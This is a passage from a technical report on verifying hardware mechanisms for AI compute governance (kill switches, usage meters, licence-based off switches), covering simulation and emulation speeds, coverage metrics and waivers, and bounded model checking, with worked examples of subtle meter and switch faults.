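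Few people have published simulations of governance features. One of the closest examples is a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote a kill switch in RTL for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both far smaller than a data-centre chip. Unlike Petrie's blocks, Forzani's switch leaves the chip running until a trusted outside monitor sends a trigger, a 64-byte encrypted message that the switch picks up from data on its way to memory. The switch authenticates the message with a secret key stored on the chip and checks a counter so that nobody can reuse an old trigger. It then disables or slows the chip's computing.

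According to the thesis's abstract, the switch authenticated triggers correctly, rejected replayed ones, and toggled as intended in the RTL work on both GPUs. Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or just under a microsecond at 1.5 GHz.

This is decent evidence that such a switch can work inside a GPU's RTL, but weaker evidence that the switch has no faults, since the abstract gives neither the number of tests nor the wrong inputs that Forzani tried. For instance, if the counter returned to zero whenever the chip lost power, every old trigger would become valid again. The obvious test of replay rejection, sending the same trigger twice and checking that the second has no effect, would miss this fault unless the testbench restarted the chip between the two triggers.

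Hasan and colleagues tested the configuration port of a real accelerator, NVDLA, whose RTL NVIDIA has published. The port, which is not a governance feature, receives requests to read or write the accelerator's settings and passes each one to the unit it concerns. An automated workflow built on language models wrote the threat model, the test plan and the testbench, which had a driver, two monitors and a scoreboard.

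The driver sent 31 requests, none with any sign of authorisation:

- one write to the memory interface
- three writes to other units that can access memory
- one read
- a scan of 18 addresses
- eight writes in quick succession

The module accepted all 31 requests and forwarded 30 to the units they addressed. The other request had an address that belongs to no unit, so the module sent it to an internal dummy. The scoreboard flagged all 30 forwarded requests as security violations because the module had not checked whether the sender had the right to make them.

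The 30 violations are less evidence than they seem, because one request would have shown the same flaw as well as the 31 did. A request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for the data and two for the type of request. None of them identifies the sender, so no circuit in the module could distinguish a privileged sender from any other.

Hasan and colleagues stress that the result also holds only for the module. Their testbench drives the module's inputs directly. In a finished chip, those inputs come from other circuits, which may include a filter that lets only a trusted controller through. With such a filter, the missing check does no harm. But if the chip's designers assumed that NVDLA does its own checking, any program that can reach the port can change the accelerator's settings. The simulation can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include the rest of the chip. The same problem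 would arise with a usage meter whose settings can be changed through such a port.

### A performance model is not the design

A more elaborate Princeton study, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), reports no RTL simulation. It proposes four throttles that slow AI work by restricting a GPU's memory system, and tests them in AccelSim, a program that models how a GPU spends its clock cycles, configured to resemble NVIDIA's A100. Cutting the usable part of the GPU's large shared cache to an eighth reduced prompt-processing performance by 80%. Increasing the cache's delay eightfold reduced text-generation performance by about as much.

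A performance model like AccelSim represents a cache by its size and delay, without the registers and gates. It is reasonable for estimating how much a throttle would slow the chip, but it can't reveal an error in the throttle's circuit, because that circuit isn't in the model. Even the estimates of the circuit's size come from formulas. For example, one throttle needs a 3-bit counter, a 1-bit credit and a 256-bit buffer in each of 40 cache banks, or 10,400 bits of storage in total.

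Ma and colleagues assume that no software can reach the throttles, and AccelSim can't test this either. They also argue that the throttles will be simple to verify because they resemble mechanisms that designers already know well. This is plausible for the throttles themselves, but less so for the circuit that authenticates the command to switch them on, which they leave to other work. (A smaller slip concerns the slowest throttle, which takes about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect. The paper converts this to 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 MHz it is 57 microseconds.)

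One of the four throttles does exist in RTL. In *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis, Malek (2026) designed and evaluated a circuit that, while the chip is running, reduces how many banks of shared memory a GPU's cores can use.

### How fast software simulators run

Neither Forzani nor Hasan and colleagues simulated anything close to the size of a data-centre accelerator, and size largely determines how fast a simulation runs. Engineers measure this speed in simulated clock cycles per second of real time. A 1.5 GHz chip runs 1.5 billion cycles in one second, which take 17 days to simulate at 1 kHz and 25 minutes at 1 MHz. Simulating a 30-day licence period would take 123 years even at 1 MHz.

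*GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly Verilator, a widely used open-source simulator, boots Linux on four processor designs. It gives each design's size in nodes, which are registers or units of logic. A student's processor with about 10,000 nodes ran at 900 kHz. Two larger designs ran at 30 kHz and 9 kHz. XiangShan, an advanced open-source processor with 6.2 million nodes, ran at only 0.9 kHz. At that speed, simulating one second of a 1.5 GHz chip's operation would take 19 days.

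GSIM's developers measured their simulator running the XiangShan processor 7.34 times faster than Verilator, at about 6.6 kHz. Verilator recomputes every node in every cycle, while GSIM skips groups of nodes whose inputs have not changed. This saves a lot of work on a processor like XiangShan, where fewer than 5% of nodes needed recomputing in an average cycle of a standard benchmark.

Skipping inactive parts saves less time on an AI accelerator, where most of the arithmetic circuits are busy at once. In *ARMOR*, Tang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that two simulators that skip inactive parts were consistently slower on accelerators than those that recompute everything, because tracking changes took more time than it saved. Their alternative takes advantage of an accelerator's repetition by packing the small numbers from many identical circuits into one computer word and processing them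 together. This made simulation of accelerators 2.7 times faster on average, and the advantage grew with the number of copies. Simulation of one design was 1.46 times faster with a 2-by-2 grid of arithmetic units and 4.63 times faster with a 20-by-20 grid. Thousands of identical security blocks might benefit in the same way, though their signature checks are a different kind of logic.

The largest of these accelerators had a 32-by-32 grid and about 155,000 nodes. A data-centre chip is much larger. Schirrmeister and De Schutter (2026) write in *Software-Defined Hardware-Assisted Verification* that designs for AI training now reach 50 billion gates or more. They work for Synopsys, which sells equipment for testing such designs, but the figure is believable for chips made of several pieces of silicon. In a 2013 comparison in DeepChip, a newsletter for chip designers, software simulators ran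 at less than one cycle per second on a design of 100 million gates. Simulators and computers have improved since then, but a 50-billion-gate design is 500 times larger.

### Simulating on GPUs

GPUs can also run simulations, and are best at running many tests of the same design side by side. The simulator in *From RTL to CUDA* ran 65,536 tests of NVDLA at once on a single GPU, 40 times faster than an 80-thread processor. The random search for the nonce fault would still need 65,536 such batches on average. Running tests in batches also doesn't shorten a long test, because each cycle depends on the one before it.

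GPUs do less well on a single test. *Manticore* (2023) reports speeds of 5 to 37 kHz for earlier GPU simulators and over 115 kHz for its own special-purpose hardware. *CCSS* (2025) notes that GPU simulators can be up to ten times slower than Verilator when they don't have thousands of uniform tests to run together. Trade commentary in SemiWiki's *Emulator-Like Simulation Acceleration on GPUs* (2025) attributes this to the fact that a GPU works best when its cores all do the same thing, while the parts of a chip mostly do different things.

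Guo, Zhang and Ren (2025) report a newer simulator up to 64 times as fast as the best ones on ordinary processors, and *ScaleRTL* (2025), which is about deep-learning accelerators, claims speedups of up to 300 times for another. These are best cases against different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied by Chen and colleagues' figures. But even at 300 times Verilator's speed on XiangShan, a simulator would run at 270 kHz and take an hour and a half to simulate one second of chip time.

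*Loom*, a simulator based on Guo and colleagues' work, accepts only inputs recorded in advance. This makes an off switch awkward to test, because the right licence depends on the nonce that the block generates during the test. A team could fix the nonces beforehand and record matching licences, but would then have to test the random number generator separately.

### Emulators and prototypes

Emulators are much faster because they spread the design over hardware that works on many parts of it at once. Some contain thousands of custom processors, while others use FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips that engineers can reconfigure by loading a file. An FPGA prototype also runs the design on FPGAs, but it is faster than an emulator and somewhat less convenient to debug.

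Cadence (2025), which sells all three kinds of tool, puts simulators in the kHz range, emulators in the MHz range and FPGA prototypes in the tens of MHz. Synopsys' *Boosting Chip Verification with Fast SoC Emulation* describes the company's ZeBu EP1 as the industry's first 10 MHz emulator. Synopsys (2025) also quotes Narendra Konda, an NVIDIA vice president, as saying that NVIDIA had reached 50 MHz on the HAPS-200 prototype. These vendors' figures are probably on the favourable side. Users in DeepChip's *CDNS Protium "dynamic duo" hooks into Palladium is Best of 2020 #5b* (2021) reported 8.3 MHz for Protium, Cadence's prototype.

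The table applies these speeds to a chip that runs at 1.5 GHz.

| Tool and design | Speed | One second of chip time | A 30-day licence | Source for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verilator, small student processor | 900 kHz | 28 minutes | 137 years | Chen and colleagues |
| Verilator, XiangShan | 0.9 kHz | 19 days | 137,000 years | Chen and colleagues |
| GSIM, XiangShan | about 6.6 kHz | 2.6 days | 19,000 years | Chen and colleagues |
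| Earlier GPU simulators | 5–37 kHz | 11 hours to 3.5 days | 3,300 to 25,000 years | *Manticore* |
| ZeBu EP1 emulator | 10 MHz | 2.5 minutes | 12 years | Synopsys |
| HAPS-200 prototype | 50 MHz | 30 seconds | 2.5 years | Synopsys |

Even the fastest tool in the table can't run through one 30-day licence in the year between chip releases. The licence in Petrie's firmware proposal, which allowed 10¹⁵ clock cycles, would take 3.2 years to run on the emulator and 231 days on the prototype. But both can run a few seconds of chip time, which is enough for many tests of firmware and short AI workloads.

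The fast machines may not have room for the whole chip. Synopsys lists the HAPS-200's capacity as up to 10.8 billion gates, about a fifth of a 50-billion-gate design. Schirrmeister and De Schutter give about 23 billion for the newest version of a related emulator, the ZeBu-200. For the largest chips they point to another emulator, the ZeBu Server 5, whose capacity Synopsys has roughly doubled. *CCSS* reports that splitting a design over more FPGAs also reduces speed sharply, since signals take longer between circuit boards than within one FPGA.

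Emulators have grown in capacity faster than in speed. An estimate published on DeepChip in 2015 put Cadence's Palladium-XP2 at 1.5 to 2 MHz, and its largest installation held about 1.1 billion gates. The ZeBu EP1's 10 MHz is five to seven times faster, while a 50-billion-gate design is about 45 times larger than that installation.

For an engineer looking for a fault, visibility, cost and recompilation time matter as well as speed. A software simulator shows every signal in every cycle and costs little, as Chen and colleagues point out, whereas prototypes are harder to look into and emulators are extremely expensive. DeepChip's users said that recompiling a changed design took one to two days for Protium and four to six for Synopsys's HAPS. Cadence's *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* (2026) describes the emulator as the tool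 for repeated rounds of compiling, running and debugging, and the prototype as the tool for long runs of a stable design.

A small governance block can be tested without any of the big machines. Petrie's blocks would have under 40,000 transistors, or about 10,000 gates. According to Siemens' *Hardware-assisted verification through the years with Veloce*, a prototype on a single FPGA may exceed 100 MHz. At 100 MHz, a circuit that takes 1,376 cycles per check, like Forzani's, could process about 73,000 messages a second. Random tests would then find the 32-bit nonce fault in 16 hours on average instead of 50 days.

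But if the faulty block compared 48 bits instead of 32, the same machine would need 123 years, because each additional bit doubles the time. Flipping the 128 bits one by one would find either fault in a fraction of a second. The checks in Petrie's blocks use public-key signatures, so they would probably also take longer than Forzani's. If each check took a million cycles, the FPGA could do only 100 a second.

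### Shortcuts and what they assume

Nobody can simulate a whole accelerator for a full licence period, so engineers change the design or its starting state to make the event they want to test happen sooner. Each change adds an assumption that some plausible faults would violate.

**Preloaded counters.** The 64-bit usage meter in the previous section wraps around after 5.1 hours at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Reaching that point on a 10 MHz emulator would take 32 days. An engineer can instead start the test with the counter 10 million below its maximum. The chip performs about 670,000 operations per cycle, so the counter wraps after 15 cycles, which even a slow simulator can run.

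The engineer has to assume that nothing important happens before the count reaches the preloaded value. Suppose the meter misses one operation in a billion because of a rare coincidence between two signals. A real meter would be 18 billion operations short by the time it wraps, but the simulation covers only 10 million operations and most likely misses none. The preloaded count also has to agree with the chip's other stored values, such as the count in its last report. Otherwise the test may pass or fail in a state that the real chip could never reach.

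Some off switches might measure a licence in clock cycles rather than operations, as Petrie's firmware version does. Thirty days at 1.5 GHz is 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles, which is too many to simulate at 0.9 kHz. A test that shortens the licence to 45,000 cycles reaches expiry within a minute at that speed.

This works if the timer behaves the same way for large numbers as for small ones. A timer with a 48-bit register doesn't, because the register holds at most 2.8 × 10¹⁴. It keeps only the lowest 48 bits of the number in a genuine 30-day licence, so the chip shuts down after 42 hours. The shortened test still passes, because 45,000 fits in the register. To check the assumption, the engineer can load the real 30-day value, read the register back in the next cycle, and use the shortened test to check expiry.

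A chip with four cores is much quicker to simulate than one with 128. It is also quicker to prepare, because a simulator first has to translate the design into a program. *RTeAAL Sim* (2026) reports that Verilator took 92 seconds to prepare an open-source processor with one core and 724 seconds with 24 cores. Another simulator, ESSENT, went from two minutes to almost four hours and needed 234 gigabytes of memory for the largest version.

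Simulating a chip with fewer cores misses any bug that appears only when many cores work together. Suppose each core performs up to 4,096 operations per cycle, and a usage meter adds up the numbers from all cores in a 16-bit register, which can hold at most 65,535. With four cores, the total is at most 16,384, and every test passes. With 128 cores at full load, the total is 524,288, which is exactly eight times 65,536, so the register wraps around to zero and the meter records no work when the chip is working hardest. The engineer can find this bug with little computation by simulating the meter alone, with each of the 128 cores replaced by a simple stand-in that only sends numbers.

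Engineers often save the state of a simulation, for example after the operating system has started, and begin later tests from there. Chen and colleagues ran only selected segments of 40 million instructions from a set of benchmark programs. Ma and colleagues simulated only the first two billion instructions of very long computations and scaled up the result, which changed the measured speed by less than 5%.

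Sampling estimates performance well because the average over typical segments is usually close to the average over the whole program. But a fault in a usage meter may occur only in atypical segments, and someone who wants to cheat the meter would try to make those segments common.

Signature checks take many cycles and rarely change from test to test, so an engineer can replace the checker with a stub that returns "valid" or "invalid" after a cycle or two. This is reasonable for tests of a whole chip, as long as the stub's signals behave like the real checker's.

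The double-counting fault from the first section depends on this. The real checker keeps `licence_valid` on for a thousand cycles, and the block adds the licence's amount in every cycle. A stub that turns the signal on for only one cycle makes the block look correct, however many licences the team tests. The team can avoid this by simulating the real checker on its own, measuring how long it keeps the signal on, and building the stub to do the same. If someone later changes the checker's timing, they have to update the stub too, or the whole-chip tests will keep passing using the old timing.

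## What coverage figures measure and miss

A simulator can measure code coverage on its own, by recording which parts of the RTL ran during the tests. For functional coverage, engineers must first list the situations that the tests should reach, such as "a licence arrives while the allowance is zero". Each entry is called a bin, and a bin is full once any test reaches that situation.

The definitions in this table mostly follow the verification guide of OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust. Mutation coverage is an addition.

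| Metric | What 100% means | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Every line of RTL ran at least once | A line may have computed a wrong value |
| Branch | Every `if` went both ways | Two conditions may never have been true in the same cycle |
| Condition | Each logical expression received every combination of inputs that the tool lists | The tool may not list every combination |
| Toggle | Every watched bit went from 0 to 1 and back | All 128 bits of a nonce can toggle even if the block compares only 32 |
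| State machine | Every state and every transition in the code occurred | The code may lack a transition, such as the one back to "locked" |
| Functional | The tests reached every situation on the list | The list may lack the situation that matters |
| Cross | The tests reached every combination of the chosen situations | The fault may need a further condition |
| Assertion | The situation that each assertion is about occurred | A requirement may have no assertion |
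| Mutation | For every deliberately inserted fault, at least one test failed | The real fault may be unlike the inserted ones |

Some of these figures can overstate how much of a design has been tested. Line coverage always counts `assign` statements, which describe permanently connected logic, as covered. If a designer writes the meter's adder this way, it counts as covered even if no test makes the chip do any work. OpenTitan's engineers measure toggle coverage only at the inputs and outputs of each block, because they consider reaching 100% across a whole design very difficult and not particularly useful.

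Assertion coverage would help catch the wrongly wired key from an earlier section, because it would show that the condition "if `licence_valid`" was never true.

### A meter that counts half the work

Suppose a usage meter watches two issue ports, A and B, through which the chip sends operations to its arithmetic circuits. Each port can send one operation per cycle. The designer writes:

```
at each clock cycle:
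  if a_fires or b_fires:   count = count + 1
```

The meter should add two when both ports fire, but it adds one. The first test fires port A 100 times with idle cycles in between, and the second does the same with port B. In both tests the count rises by 100, which matches the reference model, so both tests pass.

Line coverage is 100%, because the only line that changes the count has run. Branch coverage is also 100%, since the condition was true in some cycles and false in others. Both inputs have toggled. (Toggle coverage would show that the upper bits of the count never changed, but a test with a preloaded counter would fix that without revealing the fault.)

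Condition coverage does not always track every combination of inputs, although OpenTitan's guide describes it that way. A coverage report for OpenTitan's reset manager lists only three combinations for an "or" expression: neither input on, only the first, and only the second. It leaves out the case where both are on, presumably because neither input then decides the result alone. If combinations are counted this way, the meter's two tests also reach 100% condition coverage.

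When both ports fire in every cycle, the chip performs two million operations in a million cycles, but the meter reports one million. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would appear as 5 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold. The error is smaller at light load. If each port fires independently in a fraction *p* of all cycles, the meter misses a fraction *p*/2 of the operations, which is 5% when *p* is 10% and 45% when *p* is 90%. Someone who tested the meter on a light workload might attribute the 5% gap to a different definition of an operation.

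Code coverage misses this fault because the problem is code that isn't there. If the designer had written a separate branch for "both ports fire", branch coverage would have shown that no test reached it.

Cross coverage doesn't depend on how the designer wrote the code. In SystemVerilog, an engineer could write:

```
covergroup issue @(posedge clk);
  a: coverpoint a_fires;
  b: coverpoint b_fires;
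  a_with_b: cross a, b;
endgroup
```

The cross has four bins, and the two tests fill three of them, so cross coverage is 75%. The empty bin is the one where both ports fire. When the engineer writes a test for that case, the design's count rises by one and the reference model's by two, which exposes the fault. This works only if the reference model adds the ports separately. If the model also uses "a or b", the bin fills, the test passes, and cross coverage reaches 100% with the fault still in the design.

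Mutation coverage can lead to the same test without anyone thinking of the combination in advance. A tool makes copies of the design (mutants) with one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. Four mutants of the meter might be:

| Change to the line | Result of the two tests |
|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" | Both fail, because the count stays at zero |
| `b_fires` disappears | The second test fails |
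| The meter adds 2 instead of 1 | Both fail |
| "or" becomes "exclusive or" (one port but not both) | Both pass |

The tests detect three of the four mutants, so mutation coverage is 75%. The surviving mutant swaps "or" and "exclusive or", which differ only when both ports fire. An engineer who asks why it survived will find that no test fires both ports at once. A test that does so fails on the original design as well.

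A mutant can survive even when no test is missing. If another circuit prevented the ports from firing together, "exclusive or" would behave the same as "or", and someone would have to confirm this before dismissing the mutant. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time, since each mutant may require rerunning every test.

### Reaching a fault is not the same as detecting it

If someone deleted every comparison from the testbench, the same inputs would still run the same code. Line coverage would stay at 100% and every test would pass. Only mutation coverage would fall, to zero. On a small scale, working testbenches also run code without checking the results. Hasan and colleagues sent 31 requests to NVDLA's configuration port, and the one with an unassigned address ended up in a part of the module that no monitor observed. Code coverage would count the circuits it passed through as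 exercised, although the testbench could not check what they did with the request.

Many open hardware projects have weak checks. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for chip code written by language models, examined the projects' own testbenches and found that only about 26% contained more than one assertion and reached at least 80% code coverage. Counting assertions is a crude measure, because a testbench can check outputs in other ways. But the benchmark also found that syntactically valid generated code passed these testbenches 95–97% of the time, even though functional errors are the main problem with such code.

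Some engineers therefore test the testbench too. *CovR* (2026), a system that trains a language model to write tests, judges those tests by mutants (copies of the design with deliberate bugs) as well as coverage. Blackmore (2020), at the chipmaker Infineon, describes qualifying the verification environment as an important part of sign-off, the formal decision that a design is ready. Testing a usage meter's testbench would take fairly little computing time, because the circuit is small and each run of its block-level tests is short.

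### How the number of combinations grows

The two-port meter needs four bins if each port is either idle or issuing an operation. If each port can issue operations in four number formats, it has five possible values (idle or one of the four formats), so two ports have 5² = 25 combinations. If the chip also has three power states (full speed, slowed down and waking up) and five licence states (none, valid, on its last operation, expired, and renewal arriving), the full cross has 25 × 3 × 5 = 375 bins.

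| Ports | Idle or firing | With four formats | With three power states | With five licence states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 75 | 375 |
| 4 | 16 | 625 | 1,875 | 9,375 |
| 8 | 256 | 390,625 | 1,171,875 | 5,859,375 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹² |

The functional coverage list for the whole OpenTitan chip had 8,511 bins in 2024, fewer than the full cross for a four-port meter.

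Engineers can shorten the list by requiring only pairs of values. Eight ports form 28 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 700 bins. Pairing each port with the power and licence states adds 320, and pairing the power and licence states with each other adds 15, for a total of 1,035 instead of 5.9 million. This would catch the two-port fault. It could miss an overflow in a meter's internal sum that happens only when many ports fire at once, like the 128-core example in the previous section, so the list should also include a bin for all eight ports firing at once.

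Some combinations should never occur, such as the chip doing work without a licence. If no test has filled the bin for such a combination, marking the bin as illegal is safer than removing it from the list as unreachable. Simulators can raise an error when an illegal value occurs, so the marked bin works as a check, whereas removing it would hide a violation.

### How coverage decides that a design is ready

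OpenTitan is a useful example because the project publishes both its criteria and its results, and its chips ship in Chromebooks, according to OpenTitan's *Available Data*. Undated archived copies of its documents define five stages for each block. For blocks that engineers check mainly by simulation, OpenTitan requires roughly the following:

| Stage | Requirements |
|---|---|
| V0 | Engineers are writing the test plan and building the testbench |
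| V1 | The test plan is complete and the first basic tests pass |
| V2 | All planned tests exist, over 90% of nightly runs pass, and code and functional coverage are at least 90% |
| V2S | The tests of security countermeasures pass |
| V3 | Engineers have dealt with all bugs, every test passes, and code and functional coverage are 100%, "with waivers" |

The thresholds are not entirely consistent. OpenTitan's *Signoff Checklist* sets 70% functional coverage for V2, not 90%. For V3, it also requires the nightly tests to keep passing for at least a week.

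A waiver removes an item from the calculation. If the tests reach 940 of 1,000 items and the team waives the other 60, coverage is 940 out of 940, or 100%. OpenTitan's designers must approve each waiver and give a reason. Many waivers are harmless, such as those for code that exists only for simulation. The LOW_RISK category is for items that are too hard to reach with the available resources and that the team considers unimportant. In an off switch, one such item could be a glitch detector triggering just as a licence arrives, which an attacker could cause on purpose.

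Automatic waivers can cause a related problem by excluding security circuits from coverage. A formal tool lists code that no input can reach so that the team can exclude it. Circuits that respond to glitches may appear on this list because nothing triggers them in an undisturbed design. Under OpenTitan's checklist, engineers must therefore regenerate and review the list after they have written the security tests, which inject faults. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* also notes from experience that adding security protections can greatly disrupt progress towards coverage targets.

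In OpenTitan, a block's own maintainers propose moving it to the next stage, and other reviewers can object. If someone finds a bug after sign-off, the block goes back into development. For an off switch, going back into development helps only until tape-out, so a regulator would probably want an independent reviewer to read the waivers before then.

For a release candidate in August 2024, OpenTitan (2024) reported whole-chip coverage of 95.49% for lines, 94.76% for branches, 93.88% for conditions, 95.41% for toggles and 97.53% for assertions, from 2,688 tests. The tests filled 8,471 of the 8,511 functional bins. These figures were calculated after applying 12 files of exclusions, though eight of the files, judging by their names, concern signals with a fixed value. The V3 thresholds apply to individual blocks, so the team didn't necessarily break its own rules. Still, about one line in 22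 had not run in the whole-chip tests, and the summary doesn't show whether any of those lines matter for security.

Results for individual blocks vary much more. In July 2026 the dashboard of lowRISC, the non-profit company that hosts OpenTitan, showed 96.1% code coverage but only 13.6% functional coverage for the circuit that controls the analogue-to-digital converter. Only 58.4% of its tests passed, so a problem with the tests may explain part of the gap. The life-cycle controller, which unlocks debugging and test functions and is arguably the block most like an off switch, had about 86% code coverage and 96% functional coverage. The dashboard reports nightly test runs, so these aren't the figures at tape-out.

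Test results also need careful interpretation. In lowRISC's nightly run in March 2026, all 15 tests of whether the start-up code always verifies signatures failed. Each stopped in under 20 seconds, while comparable tests that passed took more than half an hour, so the failing tests probably stopped before checking a signature.

Graphcore, a British maker of AI accelerators, applied similar criteria. Wood (2020) lists 100% line, expression and toggle coverage, with waivers reviewed by the team at every tape-out. He also looks at the percentage of cross bins reached. He distinguishes gaps in "mission mode" (normal operation) from gaps in debug mode, presumably because debug gaps matter less to customers. Debug gaps may matter more in an off switch, since a debug port is an obvious place to attack.

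Wood also requires the random tests to run with more than ten times as many seeds (starting values for the random generator) as it took to find the last bug. If the last bug appeared about once in 1,000 seeds, the chance that 10,000 more seeds would miss an equally common bug is about 0.005%. For a bug ten times rarer, the chance is 37%. Meeting this requirement therefore gives little assurance against rare faults, such as the nonce comparison that fails once in 4.3 billion random tests.

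### Coverage and the bugs that remain

The clearest experiment on whether high coverage means few remaining bugs was done on software. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) describes how Wei and Oriol ran an automatic testing tool day and night on about a dozen servers, using program libraries with known bugs. Coverage always rose quickly, sometimes to 100%, but in most cases the tool kept finding new bugs long after coverage had levelled off. The paper concludes that past bugs are the best predictor of remaining bugs.

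This probably also applies to chips to some extent, since the two-port meter is a small example of it. But the number of past bugs is less useful for a small circuit, because a security block of 10,000 gates might have only a handful of bugs in its whole development, too few to show a trend.

Much of the evidence in hardware comes from fuzzers, which use coverage as feedback. *The Emergence of Hardware Fuzzing* (2024) concludes that their ability to find a vulnerability depends heavily on the choice of metric. *TheHuzz* (2022) gives an example involving multiplexers, circuits that select one of several inputs. An earlier fuzzer, DifuzzRTL, recognised a multiplexer written as an "if", but not the same choice written with "and" and "or", so a bug in the second version had no effect on its coverage figure. The two-port meter could use either style.

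*SoK* (2026), a review of hardware fuzzing, reports that some coverage metrics based on the registers that control multiplexers miss bugs such as illegal debug access. It also finds that published coverage results are hard to compare, because important tools don't provide a breakdown of their coverage counts. A 95% figure from one tool may therefore reflect less thorough testing than an 85% figure from another.

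Knowledge of past bugs seems to help in hardware too. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) tested a fuzzer on 90 bugs in three processor designs and found that using information about past bugs made it significantly better at finding new ones. Coverage also rose, to 89.2%, which may account for some of the improvement.

The points above concern accidental bugs. Behnam (2018) warns in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* that a malicious circuit can stay hidden in a design with 100% code coverage. An attacker can make the circuit respond only to a rare trigger and write its code so that ordinary tests exercise every line.

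### An illustrative list for a meter and a switch

Nobody seems to have published a coverage list for a governance feature. The list below is an illustration based on the properties and faults described so far. It assumes eight ports, four number formats, three power states, and an 80-bit count that firmware reads in pieces of 32 bits or fewer.

| Circuit | Situation to reach | Bins | What must happen |
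|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | No port fires, or one to eight ports fire at once in the same format, for each format | 33 | The count rises by the number of operations |
| Meter | Each pair of ports fires together | 28 | The count rises by two |
| Meter | Firmware reads the count as one piece rolls over into the next | 2 | The signed report contains a count that was correct at one moment |
| Meter | All ports fire when the count is just below its maximum | 1 | The count stops at its maximum and raises a flag |
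| Meter | Power fails while the meter is idle, counting or reporting | 3 | The new count has a new session identifier |
| Switch | A licence arrives at an allowance of zero, one or nearly full, with or without an operation in the same cycle | 5 | The allowance is exactly right afterwards |
| Switch | `licence_valid` stays on for one cycle, or as long as the real checker keeps it on | 2 | The licence counts once |
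| Switch | A properly signed licence is wrong in a single bit of the nonce | 128 | The block refuses it |
| Switch | An old licence arrives again immediately, after a new nonce, or after a restart | 3 | The block refuses it |
| Switch | The allowance runs out in each power state | 3 | The controlled logic stops |
| Switch | A genuine licence arrives after one fake, or during a flood of fakes | 2 | The block credits it before the deadline |

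That makes 210 bins. The sixth row has five instead of six because an operation at zero allowance is illegal, and the testbench should treat it as an error in every test.

Every bin also needs the check in the last column, preferably with a few mutants to confirm that the check works. *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead* (Chattar, Arm, 2020) describes tracing each requirement from the product specification to the coverage report. Here, this would reveal a requirement that has no bin, but not one missing from the specification, such as a ceiling on the allowance.

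Even 100% coverage on this list would leave gaps. Apart from the 28 pairs, no bin requires ports to use different formats at once, so a meter that miscounts only when three ports use three different formats could pass. The bins also record only activity at the eight ports, so they miss any work that reaches the arithmetic circuits by another path. Finding such a path takes a different kind of analysis, which traces how information flows through the design.

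## What formal proof shows

The coverage list in the previous section has 128 bins for licences whose nonce is wrong in a single bit, but none for a nonce that is wrong in two bits. A formal proof covers every nonce, every delay between messages and every order of events without listing them, provided that the engineer has stated the right property and made no false assumptions about the circuit's surroundings.

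### An off switch as a set of states

A model checker works on a mathematical description of the design. A state is one set of values for all the registers. *Leveraging Datapath Propagation in IC3 for Hardware Model Checking* (2023) gives the usual form of the description: the state variables, a formula I that is true for the initial states, a formula T that is true when one state can follow another, and the property P to be checked. Inputs count as state variables that can take any value in any cycle, so the description includes everything an attacker could send.

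Part of an off switch is small enough to write out in full. Suppose the logic it controls is a three-stage pipeline. An operation moves forward one stage per cycle and its result appears while it is in stage 3, so three operations can be under way at once. The block subtracts one from the allowance when an operation finishes, as in the first section's sample code:

```
issue      = request and (allowance > 0)
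stage1′    = issue
stage2′    = stage1
stage3′    = stage2
allowance′ = allowance + amount × credit − stage3, but at least 0
```

The signal `request` is on when the chip has an operation to start. These lines define T, and every register is zero in the initial state. The property is that no result appears when the allowance is zero, written `stage3 → allowance > 0`.

### Searching the first k cycles

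Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of cycles, k. The tool builds this formula, in which ∧ means "and":

```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))
```

The formula is true for a run of the design that starts in an initial state, follows T for k cycles and violates P at some point. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, either finds such a run or proves that none exists.

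For the off switch there is none with k = 4. With k = 5, the solver finds this one:

| Cycle | Allowance | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – | A licence for one operation arrives |
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | Operation A starts |
| 2 | 1 | A | – | – | B starts |
| 3 | 1 | B | A | – | C starts |
| 4 | 1 | C | B | A | A's result appears, and D starts |
| 5 | 0 | D | C | B | B's result appears at zero allowance |

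C and D finish in the next two cycles, so a licence for one operation produces four results. (The first section's sample code would do worse, because it subtracts without stopping at zero. B's result would turn an allowance of zero into the largest number that the register can hold.)

An engineer who stopped at k = 4 would have seen no violation, and the bounds reached in practice can also be too short to cover the behavior that matters. Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *SecIC3*, gave two leading model checkers an hour for each of ten designs. Neither got past the first 14 cycles of a floating-point multiplier or the first 62 of a divider. Forzani's kill switch takes about 1,376 cycles to check one message, so a search of 62 cycles would end before the switch had accepted or rejected anything. Even a bound of a million cycles covers only two-thirds of a millisecond at 1.5 GHz.

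### Two ways to repair the switch

One way to handle the counterexample is to keep the circuit and relax the property. A helper register, `late`, counts the results that appear while the allowance is zero and resets to zero when the allowance rises. The new property is `late ≤ 3`, or `late ≤ d` for a pipeline with d stages.

Three extra operations hardly matter on a licence for a billion. But if the authoriser issued licences for one operation at a time, the owner could get four times the authorised work. The property also limits the number of late results but not when they appear. In a real pipeline, an operation waiting for data from memory might finish much later.

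The alternative is to change the circuit so that each operation reserves its share of the allowance when it starts. A new register, `reserved`, holds the number of operations under way:

```
issue     = request and (allowance > reserved)
reserved′ = reserved + issue − stage3
```

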